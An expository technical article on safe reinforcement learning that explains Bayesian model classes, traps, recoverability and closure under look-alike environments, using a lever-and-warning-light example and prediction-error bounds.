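# Safe Reinforcement Learning from Uncertainty About the Environment: Candidate Environments, Bayesian Belief and Caution

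## The setting: an agent that does not know its environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which programs learn how to act by trial and error. The program is called an agent, and whatever it acts on is called its environment. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its task is to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible over time. Such agents have learned to play backgammon, Go and dozens of Atari video games.

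Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes reinforcement learning from planning, where the designer provides a correct description of the environment and the only difficulty is computing what to do. A reinforcement learner has no such description and must find out what its actions do, mostly by taking them. This is fine in a video game, but a robot that drives off a cliff to see what happens can't use what it learned.

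Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn without such mistakes. One line of work starts from the agent's ignorance of its environment. If the agent keeps several candidate descriptions of it, and an untried action ends in disaster in some of them, the agent has a reason to avoid that action. The question is whether this reason is ever strong enough to make the agent careful, and what its beliefs and rewards must be like for that to happen. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that they hoped would be careful for this reason. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) ask a similar question: can an agent avoid irreparable errors on its own by acting cautiously when its inputs look unfamiliar? They assume the agent can do nothing at any time without penalty, a generous assumption that doesn't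 hold for a surgical robot halfway through an operation.

### Actions, observations and histories

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. A designer can shift and rescale any bounded rewards to fit this range without changing which behaviour is best. Leike gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal.

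The history $h_{<t}$ is the full record of actions, observations and rewards before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in light of that record, written $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$. An environment $\nu$ is the matching rule for the other side of the exchange: given everything that has happened and the action just taken, it gives the probability $\nu(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$ of each possible next observation and reward. Together the two rules fix the probability of every history:

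$$P^\pi_\nu(h_{\le t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\, \nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k} a_k)$$

There are infinitely many possible environments $\nu$. The agent is in one of them, the true environment $\mu$, but does not know which. It receives only the observations and rewards that follow the actions it takes in $\mu$. It gets no direct evidence about what would have followed other actions, though this evidence would be especially useful when those actions are dangerous.

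This model places the agent outside its environment, sending actions to it and receiving observations from it. Leike points out that this separation is accurate for a chess program but often false for a machine in the physical world, whose actions could damage or alter the hardware it runs on. The theory mostly leaves out these effects of the agent's actions on itself.

### Discounting and value

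An agent that runs forever could collect an infinite total of reward, and infinite totals are no use for comparing policies. The usual repair is a discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which makes a reward $k$ steps away count only $\gamma^k$ as much as a reward now. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after history $h_{<t}$, is then

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\; \mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\!\left[\, \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t} \right]$$

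where $\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu$ is the average over everything that could happen when $\pi$ acts in $\nu$. The factor $1-\gamma$ is there for convenience. The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying by $1-\gamma$ turns the sum into a weighted average, and an average of rewards between 0 and 1 is itself between 0 and 1. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use the same scaling for agents in the tradition of AIXI, an idealised learner for arbitrary computable environments. A policy that earns 0.5 at every step has value 0.5, which makes the numbers easy to read.

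Splitting off the next step gives a relation that does most of the work in calculations, the Bellman equation. The value now is the expected value of

$$(1-\gamma)\, r_t + \gamma\, V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t+1})$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ the next reward therefore carries a tenth of the weight and the whole of the remaining future carries nine tenths.

How far ahead such an agent looks depends on $\gamma$ alone. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) uses $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the effective horizon, which is 10 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$. Kim and Lee define it as the smallest number of steps $H$ after which the leftover weight $\gamma^H$ is at most a tolerance $\eta$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the first 22 steps hold at least 90% of the weight and the first 44 hold at least 99%. A disaster that begins fifty steps from now and lasts forever can therefore lower the agent's value today by at most about half a percentage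 point, so the agent can give little weight to a disaster even when it is certain that one is coming.

The optimal value $V^*_\nu$ is the highest value any policy achieves in $\nu$, and $\pi^*_\nu$ is a policy that achieves it. Such a policy always exists when the sets of actions and observations are finite and rewards are bounded. If the agent knew $\mu$ and had enough computing power, it could follow $\pi^*_\mu$.

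### Why the environment may depend on the whole history

Most of the field works with a narrower kind of environment, the Markov decision process, or MDP, which *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to Bellman in 1957. In an MDP, the latest observation, called the state, contains everything relevant to what happens next, so the agent needs no memory to act well. The standard theory also assumes a finite number of states. Most Atari games fit this framework once the program treats the last four frames of the screen as a single observation. MDPs are popular because, with few enough states, an algorithm can visit each one many times and measure what every action does there.

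A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, still has a state that obeys the Markov rule, but the agent cannot see it. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) uses grids of this type in its experiments. The agent sees four bits, each showing whether one neighbouring tile is a wall. Many positions produce the same four bits, so the agent has to remember how it reached a tile to know where it is. The bits also don't distinguish an empty tile from one that gives reward.

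An environment that may depend on the entire history is more general still, but Leike observes that any such environment is a POMDP with infinitely many states if the history itself is the state. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example that no finite set of states can represent. The agent receives a reward of 1 when its latest action is the word "prime" or "composite" and the word correctly describes the number of the current time step, and 0 otherwise. A more ordinary example is an environment that contains another learner. A learner's behaviour changes with experience, so the latest observation of it is seldom enough to predict what it will do.

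The extra generality matters in practice for safety. In a small MDP, an agent can be cautious by watching a trusted person and taking only actions that the person has taken from the same state. Cohen and Hutter explain that this method fails in complex environments, where the same state hardly ever comes up twice, and in environments that change over time, where an action that was safe last month may not be safe now. The agent has to judge situations it has never been in, so it needs some view about which environments are possible.

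### Traps, recovery and regret

A trap is a situation that the agent cannot leave and in which its reward is permanently worse. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives almost the smallest possible example. The agent starts in a state where action $a$ gives a reward of 1 each time. If it ever takes action $b$, it moves to a second state and receives 0 forever, whatever it does.

An ergodic environment contains no traps, though an environment can be free of traps without being ergodic. Cohen and colleagues use the word for MDPs in which the agent can get from any state to any other under a suitable policy, so that "every mistake can be recovered from". (Leike reserves "ergodic" for the stricter case where every policy, even a foolish one, eventually reaches every state, and says "weakly communicating" for the looser one. The looser sense is the useful one here.)

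The standard measure of how much an agent loses by not knowing its environment is regret. In discounted form it is the gap, from the very start, between the best possible value in the true environment and the value of the agent's policy:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, \mu) = V^*_\mu(\text{start}) - V^\pi_\mu(\text{start})$$

Many papers instead add up undiscounted rewards over $m$ steps and measure how regret grows with $m$. If the agent can repair an error, it loses only a fixed amount of reward, and the average loss per step tends to zero as $m$ grows. In Kosoy's example, an agent that takes $b$ at the first step loses 1 at every step, so its regret after $m$ steps is $m$. Kosoy defines a trap as something that forces regret to grow in proportion to time. At the start, the agent cannot tell this environment from the one with $a$ and $b$ exchanged, so no algorithm can guarantee low regret in both.

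Theorists have mostly assumed the problem away. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) categorizes the ways they do this. Some assume that the agent can reach any state from any other. Some return the agent to the start after each attempt. Others, less obviously, measure regret only from the state the agent has reached. An agent stuck in a trap then incurs no further regret, because all its actions are now equally bad.

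The assumption of resets, at least, matters in practice. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) made a simulated hazard progressively harder to escape and compared learning methods with and without resets. Those without resets included several built for safety or for learning their own way back to the start. As escape became harder, every method without resets ended up in the trap, while the methods with resets kept learning steadily. The learned recovery behaviours worked while deviations were easy to reverse, but failed once the hazard's pull exceeded the force the agent could exert.

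Talk of states and of getting from one to another does not carry over well to environments that depend on the whole history, where strictly speaking nothing ever happens twice. Leike's substitute is a condition called recoverability. Imagine two agents in $\mu$, one following the best policy and the other following the worst policy imaginable, both for $t-1$ steps. Then both switch to optimal play. The environment is recoverable if the gap between their expected values from that point on goes to zero as $t$ grows:

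$$\sup_\pi \left|\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu\!\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\!\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\right] \right| \to 0$$

This condition is demanding when the discount factor is fixed. The agent's horizon never lengthens, so the environment has to allow faster and faster recovery as time goes on. Leike notes that even weakly communicating environments then fail to meet the condition.

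### An example: the lever

For example, suppose an agent faces a lever and does not know what it does. The agent could be in either a good environment or a trap environment, and it has three possible actions.

| Action | In the good environment | In the trap environment |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | pays 0.5 this step, changes nothing | pays 0.5 this step, changes nothing |
| Lever | pays 1 this step and every step after, whatever the agent does | pays 0 this step and every step after, whatever the agent does |
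| Inspect | pays 0 this step, shows that the environment is good | pays 0 this step, shows that the environment is the trap |

The discount factor is 0.9. The agent knows the whole table and is unsure only about which column describes its environment. It assigns probability $p$ to the trap environment.

Pulling the lever is irreversible in both columns, so neither environment is ergodic, but only one contains a trap. In the good environment, an agent can delay pulling the lever for any length of time and the best value it can still attain is 1, the same as if it had not delayed. The gap in Leike's condition is therefore zero, and the environment is recoverable. In the trap environment, a single pull reduces the best attainable value from 0.5 to 0, and the gap stays at 0.5 forever. An irreversible action is not necessarily disastrous, and an agent that avoided every irreversible action would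 also miss the benefit of the good lever.

The two possible mistakes have the same regret of 0.5. An agent that pulls immediately in the trap environment has value 0 when it could have had 0.5, and an agent that plays safe forever in the good environment has value 0.5 when it could have had 1. But the first agent loses the full 0.5 with its first action, while the second loses it gradually and can start pulling at any step. If it plays safe once and then pulls, its value is $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.95$, a regret of only 0.05.

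Playing safe also gives the same reward in both columns, so the agent learns nothing about the lever from it, however many times it does so. To learn about the lever, the agent has to pull it or inspect it, and inspecting gives no reward for that step. The definitions so far don't specify how the agent should use $p$ to choose among the three actions.

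## The class of candidate environments

In the lever example, the agent considers two descriptions of its environment and no others. The set of candidates an agent considers is its model class, $\mathcal{M}$. Each candidate $\nu$ in the class has a prior weight $w(\nu)$, which is the agent's probability, before it has observed anything, that $\nu$ is the true environment. The weights add up to 1. Averaging the candidates' predictions with these weights gives the mixture $\xi$, the agent's own prediction of what an action will lead to. At the first step it is

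$$\xi(o_1 r_1 \mid a_1) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, \nu(o_1 r_1 \mid a_1)$$

For the lever, the mixture gives probability $p$ to a reward of 0 after a pull and $1-p$ to a reward of 1.

Kim and Lee require every weight to be positive and the class to be countable, meaning its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The second requirement follows from the first, because an uncountable collection of positive numbers can't add up to 1.

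The designer chooses the class before the agent takes its first action, and the agent never adds to it. The agent can only treat what happens later as evidence for some candidates over others. Classes range from two members to infinitely many.

### A short list of hypotheses

Short lists arise naturally when experts disagree. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, give the example of a plan to preserve an endangered bird species, where each expert has a different model of how the population responds. Each model becomes one candidate. (They decline to weigh the experts against each other and look for a policy that does well under all the models. They also warn that the experts must measure reward on the same scale, or the one who uses the largest numbers will distort the result.)

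A designer can also produce a list of candidate environments by specifying everything about an environment except one detail. In *AIXIjs* (2017), Aslanides built small working versions of AIXI and related agents and ran them in grid mazes. The agent can move through empty tiles but not walls. A dispenser sometimes gives a large reward, at random. A trap holds the agent forever at the lowest reward. Since the agent senses only neighbouring walls, it can't tell a trap from an empty tile without stepping on it.

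In the simplest class for this maze, the agent has a correct map of everything except the dispenser's location. There is one candidate for each tile where the dispenser could be, so a 10 by 10 maze gives at most 100 candidates. The class grows quickly if the designer leaves more unknown. With three dispensers on 100 possible tiles, it has 161,700 candidates.

### A family with adjustable parts

Now suppose the agent has no map, and each of the 100 tiles may be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. There are $4^{100}$ possible mazes, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$, which is too many for any computer to list. *AIXIjs* gives a much smaller example, a 6 by 6 maze with only walls and empty tiles. Even this has $2^{36}$ layouts, about 70 billion, and a laptop runs out of memory trying to store them.

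The solution is to keep a separate belief about each tile. Aslanides used a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about probabilities. It has one count for each type of tile, and the estimated probability of a type is its share of the total. If all four counts start at 1, each type has probability 1/4. An observation that indicates one type adds 1 to that type's count. Aslanides and colleagues adjusted the starting counts so that one observation is enough to tell whether a tile is a wall, while identifying a dispenser takes repeated visits because it gives a reward only some of the time.

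The agent then stores 400 counts instead of $10^{60}$ weights. It can still compute its probability for any complete maze by multiplying the 100 tile probabilities. An observation changes only the beliefs about nearby tiles, so an update takes the same time however large the maze is.

This works because the model treats the tiles as independent, which is an assumption about the environment. An agent that has found traps on three tiles in a row does not assign a higher probability to a trap on the fourth.

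### Every environment within a computing budget

Both maze classes assume that the designer knows the environment is a maze. Cohen and Hutter assume much less. Their class contains every environment that some program can simulate within given limits on time and memory. The program reads the agent's actions and random bits, and it must print each observation and reward before it reads the next action. The limits may grow with the number of steps. For example, the class could contain every environment whose first $t$ steps a program can simulate in time polynomial in $t$.

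This class includes mazes of every size. It also includes the prime-or-composite environment, and environments containing other learning programs, provided those run fast enough. The class is infinite but countable, because every program is a finite string of symbols.

### Every semicomputable environment

Theorists who remove the limits altogether usually use the semicomputable environments, a slightly larger class than the computable ones. An environment is semicomputable if a program can keep raising an estimate of each of its probabilities towards the true value, even if the program can never determine how close the estimate is. The larger class is easier to handle mathematically because a program can list all the semicomputable environments, while no program can list all the computable ones without including others. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the semicomputable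 environments as arguably the most general.

The agent can't give infinitely many candidates equal weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, for the problem of predicting a sequence, that the weight should fall with the length of a candidate's description. Marcus Hutter applied the idea to agents in 2000. The weights are

$$w(\nu) \propto 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 more bits to describe gets about a millionth of the weight. Simple environments get most of the weight and no candidate gets zero.

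AIXI is the agent that plans with this mixture. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists the computability of the environment and this prior among AIXI's core assumptions. The prior also depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. Changing the language changes $K$ by at most a constant, but Leike points out that the constant can be large and that some languages make AIXI behave very badly.

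### Realizability

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is in the class and has positive prior weight:

$$\mu \in \mathcal{M} \quad \text{and} \quad w(\mu) > 0$$

The class must contain $\mu$ itself, not just something close to it, and the weight $w(\mu)$ must be positive. The weight may be tiny, and the agent need not have any idea which candidate is the true one. Bayesian updating multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on how well the candidate predicted the latest observation, so a weight that starts at zero stays at zero no matter how much evidence the agent sees.

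Enlarging the class makes realizability more likely to hold. For the class of 100 mazes, realizability requires the agent's map to be right about every wall and trap. For the semicomputable class, it requires only that some program could generate the agent's observations and rewards with the right probabilities. Leike considers this a weak assumption even for the physical world, because current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and a finite volume with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information.

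Even AIXI's semicomputable class excludes environments that contain a second AIXI, because AIXI is itself incomputable.

A larger class takes more computation when the agent works from an explicit list, because the agent has to update the probability of every candidate after every observation. The Dirichlet counts avoid this for mazes, but only because mazes divide neatly into tiles.

| Class | Number of candidates | Work after each observation | A danger outside the class |
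|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with one hidden dispenser | At most 100 | One update per candidate | A trap missing from the map |
| Maze with unknown tiles | $4^{100}$ | A few changes to the counts | A tile that becomes a trap at step 1,000 |
| Programs within a time and memory limit | Infinite | In general, too much to do exactly | A danger that takes too long to simulate |
| All semicomputable environments | Infinite | No program can do it exactly | Harm done by a second AIXI |

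A larger class also divides the same total weight among more candidates, which usually leaves less for the true one, $\mu$. Many guarantees about these agents get weaker as $w(\mu)$ shrinks.

### Which dangers the agent can conceive of

Suppose the agent with the map is in a maze where the map shows one of the traps as an empty tile. The tile is harmless in all of the agent's candidate environments, so the mixture gives probability 0 to getting stuck there. The agent will walk across the tile whenever that is the shortest route to its destination. Making it more cautious would not help, because caution can only affect how the agent treats dangers that are in its class. An agent without a map, starting with equal counts, gives each unvisited tile a probability of 1/4 of being a trap, so it has a reason to avoid the tile even if its rewards and its rule for choosing actions are the same as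 the first agent's.

Cohen and Hutter raise a related objection to earlier work on robust planning in MDPs with finitely many states. Those methods consider the worst case within a margin of error around the transition probabilities, the chances of moving from one state to another. The agent therefore needs to know these probabilities approximately for every state. To learn them by exploring, it would have to visit every failure state it is supposed to avoid.

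A designer could add a candidate for each danger they can list in advance, but a complicated environment will have many dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Look-alike environments and closure

Cohen and Hutter instead use a class that already contains a dangerous version of every candidate. Their construction starts from an event $E$, a set of histories that each end in an action. The event happens when the agent's history, including the action it has just taken, is in the set. Examples are "the agent pulls the lever" and "the agent sends its thousandth email".

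For a candidate $\nu$, let $\nu_E$ be the environment that gives the same probabilities as $\nu$ until $E$ happens. From then on, the observations continue as before but the reward is always 0. Before $E$ happens, the agent cannot tell this look-alike environment from $\nu$ by anything it observes.

A class is closed under a family of events if, for every candidate and every event in the family, it also contains the altered copy:

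$$\nu \in \mathcal{M} \;\Rightarrow\; \nu_E \in \mathcal{M}$$

Classes of programs tend to have this property. Given a program that simulates $\nu$, a programmer can add a check at each step for whether $E$ has happened and set every reward to 0 once it has. The new program takes longer to run, but it still runs in polynomial time if the original program and the checks do. The class therefore contains $\nu_E$ for every event $E$ that a program can recognise quickly enough, even if nobody has identified the event beforehand or knows that it is dangerous.

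Solomonoff's weights also give the copy a reasonable share of the belief. Its shortest description is no longer than the descriptions of $\nu$ and $E$ combined, plus a fixed amount of extra code. If $E$ takes 20 bits to describe, the copy's weight is at least about a millionth of $\nu$'s weight, apart from a constant factor for the extra code.

In the lever example, the original class of two candidates is not closed. Let $E$ be the event that the agent pulls the lever. In the altered copy of the good environment, inspection wrongly shows that the environment is good, and pulling the lever brings a reward of 0 forever. This copy differs from the trap environment, where inspection correctly shows a trap, so it is not in the class.

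Suppose the agent faces the lever with the faulty gauge. It inspects, sees that the environment is good, and rules out the trap environment. Only the good environment is left in its class, so it pulls the lever. An agent that always planned for the worst remaining candidate would do the same, since only one candidate remains.

Adding the faulty gauge gives a class of three, with prior weights of 0.6 for the good environment, 0.3 for the trap and 0.1 for the faulty gauge. The same inspection rules out the trap but not the faulty gauge, which the agent now gives a probability of 0.1/0.7, or one in seven. An agent that planned for the worst remaining candidate would now refuse to pull. The class is closed under $E$, because altering the trap or the faulty gauge from the pull onwards changes nothing.

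The class of all MDPs with a given set of states fails the test too. In $\nu_E$, the same observation and action can give a good reward if $E$ has not happened and 0 if it has, so $\nu_E$ is no longer an MDP. An agent that considers only MDPs can learn that a state is dangerous, but it can't suspect that pressing a button for the thousandth time will ruin a state that has always been safe.

Closure ensures that the class includes a danger, but it doesn't determine how much that danger influences the agent. A class of programs also contains the opposite copy, in which the reward after $E$ is 1 forever, and the two copies have descriptions of about the same length. An agent that averages over its candidates has to weigh the two against each other. Cohen and Hutter use closure in a safety proof, but their agent plans for the worst case instead. The class also contains altered copies for harmless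 events, so the construction gives an agent reason to suspect anything it has never done before.

### Hidden states and unknown environments

In most of these examples, the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. An agent can also know its environment perfectly but not the environment's current state, for example when it has a correct map of the maze but wakes up on an unknown tile. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* that a POMDP captures uncertainty about the state within one model, not about the model itself. Aslanides and colleagues similarly distinguish uncertainty about the environment, which is in the weights $w(\nu)$, from noise within an environment, which is in the probabilities that $\nu$ assigns to observations. If the agent knows that a dispenser gives a reward half the time, further visits won't help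 it predict the next one.

Nevertheless, uncertainty about the environment can be turned into uncertainty about a hidden state. Bovy and colleagues prove this for finite lists of POMDPs. Suppose the candidates share the same states, actions and observations, and let $T_\nu(s' \mid s, a)$ be the probability in $\nu$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$. Build one large POMDP whose states are pairs $(s, \nu)$. The second part of the pair records which environment is real, and it never changes:

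$$T\big((s', \nu') \mid (s, \nu), a\big) = \begin{cases} T_\nu(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } \nu' = \nu \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Observations and rewards in state $(s, \nu)$ follow the rules of $\nu$. The agent never sees $\nu$ directly. If the agent has prior weights, the large POMDP starts in a state belonging to $\nu$ with probability $w(\nu)$, and the agent's belief about the hidden state includes its belief about the environment. The lever example becomes a POMDP with two possible starting states, "good" and "trap", and inspecting reveals which one the agent is in.

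One can describe the maze as $4^{100}$ environments or as a single environment whose hidden state includes the whole map. *AIXIjs* uses the second description when it introduces the maze as a POMDP.

The same idea works when the unknowns are continuous quantities, such as the transition probabilities of an MDP. *Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds the unknown parameters to the state. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) instead adds the history, which contains all the agent's evidence about those parameters. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a version for agents that know neither the rules nor the current state, in which each state combines the physical situation with Dirichlet counts.

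The conversion lets an agent use planning methods designed for POMDPs, and it need not make the problem fundamentally harder. Planning for a fixed number of steps in a known POMDP is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the problem's size. Brice and colleagues proved that finding the best guaranteed reward across a finite list of POMDPs is also PSPACE-complete.

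The part of the state that identifies the environment still differs from an ordinary hidden state because it stays fixed. Some robust planning methods allow the environment to change at every step, and Bovy and colleagues argue that these are too conservative when the environment is unknown but fixed. If the environment could change after each action, the agent could not rely on an earlier inspection of the lever when deciding whether to pull it.

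The large POMDP is also never ergodic when there are two or more candidates, because the identity is fixed. Even if the agent can recover from every mistake within each environment, no policy takes it from a state in one environment to a state in another. Guarantees that assume every state is reachable therefore don't apply to the large POMDP. The conversion still requires realizability, since the hidden identity can only take values in $\mathcal{M}$.

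## Learning from observations, and what they leave unsettled

The agent starts with prior weights and revises them after every step. The standard results about how well this works all assume realizability.

### Bayes' rule for environments

To update its weights, the agent multiplies each prior weight by the probability that the candidate gave to everything observed so far. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

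$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = \frac{w(\nu) \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} \nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k} a_k)}{\sum_{\nu' \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu') \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} \nu'(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k} a_k)}$$

This is the posterior weight of $\nu$. The probabilities with which the agent chose its actions cancel, because they would multiply the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same number. The agent therefore learns about its environment only from what follows its actions, not from having chosen them.

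The mixture changes along with the weights. At step $t$ it is

$$\xi(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, \nu(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$$

Suppose the lever comes with a warning light, and the agent can no longer inspect. At each step the light blinks with probability 0.1 in the good environment and 0.3 in the trap environment. The agent starts with $p = 0.2$ for the trap and plays safe while it watches. If the light blinks at the first step, the new probability of the trap is

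$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.06}{0.14} \approx 0.43$$

If the light stays dark for five steps instead, the probability is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7^5}{0.2 \times 0.7^5 + 0.8 \times 0.9^5} \approx \frac{0.034}{0.506} \approx 0.066$$

The arithmetic is easier with odds, and the odds of trap to good start at 1 to 4. Each blink multiplies them by 3 and each quiet step multiplies them by 7/9, in any order, so it takes five quiet steps to more than cancel the effect of one blink. The mixture's probability of a blink at the next step is 0.14 at the start, 0.19 after one blink, and 0.11 after five quiet steps and no blinks.

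No number of blinks rules out the good environment completely. Leike points out that this is typical of stochastic candidates, whereas a single wrong prediction eliminates a deterministic one. Still, the evidence builds up quickly. In the trap environment, a typical run of 50 steps has 15 blinks, which raises the probability of the trap from 0.2 to 0.998. In the good environment, a typical run of the same length has 5 blinks, which lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.0007.

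### How many prediction errors the agent can make

The general results start from a simple fact about averages. Let $P^\pi_\xi$ be the mixture's distribution over whole histories when the agent follows policy $\pi$. It is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and one of the terms is $w(\mu) P^\pi_\mu$. Therefore, for every history,

$$P^\pi_\xi(h_{<t}) \ge w(\mu)\, P^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$$

This property is called dominance, or a "grain of truth" in game theory. If the lever is a trap and the agent gave that possibility a prior weight of 0.2, then the mixture assigns every sequence of blinks at least a fifth of its true probability.

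Dominance limits how often the agent can be wrong. The simplest case is a true environment with no randomness and an agent that always guesses the observation that $\xi$ makes most probable. If a guess is wrong, $\xi$ gave the correct observation a probability of at most 1/2. Each mistake at least halves the probability that $\xi$ gives to the true sequence of observations, and dominance keeps this probability from falling below $w(\mu)$. So the agent can make at most $\log_2(1/w(\mu))$ mistakes ever. If the true environment started with a weight of one in a million, the agent would make at most 19 mistakes.

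In an environment with randomness, even an agent that knew $\mu$ would often guess wrong, so the comparison has to be between probabilities. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, gives a bound on the total squared difference between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones. Write $\xi_t(x)$ and $\mu_t(x)$ for the probabilities that $\xi$ and $\mu$ give to $x$ as the next observation and reward. Then

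$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu\!\left[\, \sum_x \big(\mu_t(x) - \xi_t(x)\big)^2 \right] \le \ln \frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

The proof uses the fact that the squared difference at each time step is at most the relative entropy, which is the expected value of $\ln(\mu_t/\xi_t)$. These logarithms sum over the history to $\ln(P^\pi_\mu / P^\pi_\xi)$, which is at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$ by dominance.

The bound is about 1.6 for a prior weight of 0.2 and 13.8 for a weight of one in a million. With equal weights, making the class a thousand times larger adds only 6.9. Hutter also uses the bound to show that the expected number of steps at which the mixture gives some outcome a probability that is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))/\varepsilon^2$. For a weight of one in a million and an error of 0.1, that is about 1,400 steps. The bound does not determine when these steps occur,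 so an agent could predict perfectly for years and then make a large error when some event happens for the first time.

With Solomonoff's weights, the bound becomes $K(\mu) \ln 2$, which is about 693 for an environment whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the deterministic version a strong result, since it means that the universal mixture comes to predict any computable sequence with high probability after a relatively short initial segment.

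*Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that the error bounds are tight for some classes and weights, so no other prediction method can improve on them in general. For example, suppose the class contains all $2^n$ sequences of $n$ zeros and ones, with equal weights. Whatever rule the agent uses for guessing, one of these sequences differs from its guess at every step, so the agent makes $n$ mistakes on that sequence, which is exactly $\log_2(2^n)$.

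A fixed bound on total error also requires a countable class of environments. The Dirichlet counts for maze tiles describe unknown probabilities that can take any value between 0 and 1, and no single value has positive weight. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) shows that for most families with $d$ continuous unknowns, the bound after $n$ steps grows like $\tfrac{d}{2} \ln n$. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 adds about 2.3 to the bound for each unknown. The agent keeps making errors, but they become very rare.

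### Merging of opinions

An agent that plans ahead needs more than accurate predictions of the next step, since a disaster may come long after the action that caused it. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much stronger result in 1962. Dominance is enough to ensure that, with probability 1,

$$\sup_A \left|\, P^\pi_\xi(A \mid h_{<t}) - P^\pi_\mu(A \mid h_{<t}) \right| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

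where $A$ ranges over all events, including events about the entire infinite future. The agent's opinions merge with the truth. Leike illustrates this with an old puzzle about ravens. If every raven in the true environment is black, the agent's probability that it will never see a raven of another colour approaches 1, although it has only ever seen finitely many ravens.

Leike argues that an agent needs this property more than it needs a good record of guesses. In the warning light example, "no blink" is the best guess at every step in both environments, so an agent certain of the wrong environment would guess right exactly as often as one certain of the right environment, and only their probabilities would differ.

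Merging also makes the agent's estimate of its own prospects accurate. A policy's value is an average of rewards between 0 and 1, so two environments that disagree about the probability of any event by at most $\varepsilon$ give the policy values that differ by at most $\varepsilon$. It follows that

$$V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability 1, for the policy $\pi$ that the agent follows. The theorem sets no deadline for this. Cohen and Hutter wrote in 2020 that, for agents in general environments, they knew of no performance bound for a finite number of steps except the one on prediction error.

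### How far the true environment's weight can fall

The mixture can predict well even if the true environment has little weight, as long as the other candidates with weight make similar predictions. But some agents base their decisions on individual candidates instead of the mixture, so they need the true environment to keep enough weight to affect those decisions.

Bad luck can reduce the true environment's weight. In the trap environment, the light stays dark for the first five steps about 17% of the time, and the weight then drops from 0.2 to 0.066. Longer dark runs would reduce it further, but they are less likely. We can calculate how much less likely using the inverse of the weight, $1/w(\mu \mid h_{<t})$, which rises when the weight falls.

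If the lever is a trap, this inverse starts at 5. A blink, which has probability 0.3, brings it down to 2.33. A quiet step, which has probability 0.7, raises it to 6.14. The average is $0.3 \times 2.33 + 0.7 \times 6.14 = 5$, exactly where it started. The same calculation works for any class:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\frac{1}{w(\mu \mid h_{<t+1})} \,\middle|\, h_{<t} a_t\right] = \sum_{x:\, \mu_t(x) > 0} \mu_t(x)\, \frac{\xi_t(x)}{w(\mu \mid h_{<t})\, \mu_t(x)} \le \frac{1}{w(\mu \mid h_{<t})}$$

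The factor $\mu_t(x)$ cancels, and the remaining probabilities $\xi_t(x)$ add up to at most 1. They add up to less than 1 when the mixture gives some probability to observations that can't happen in the true environment.

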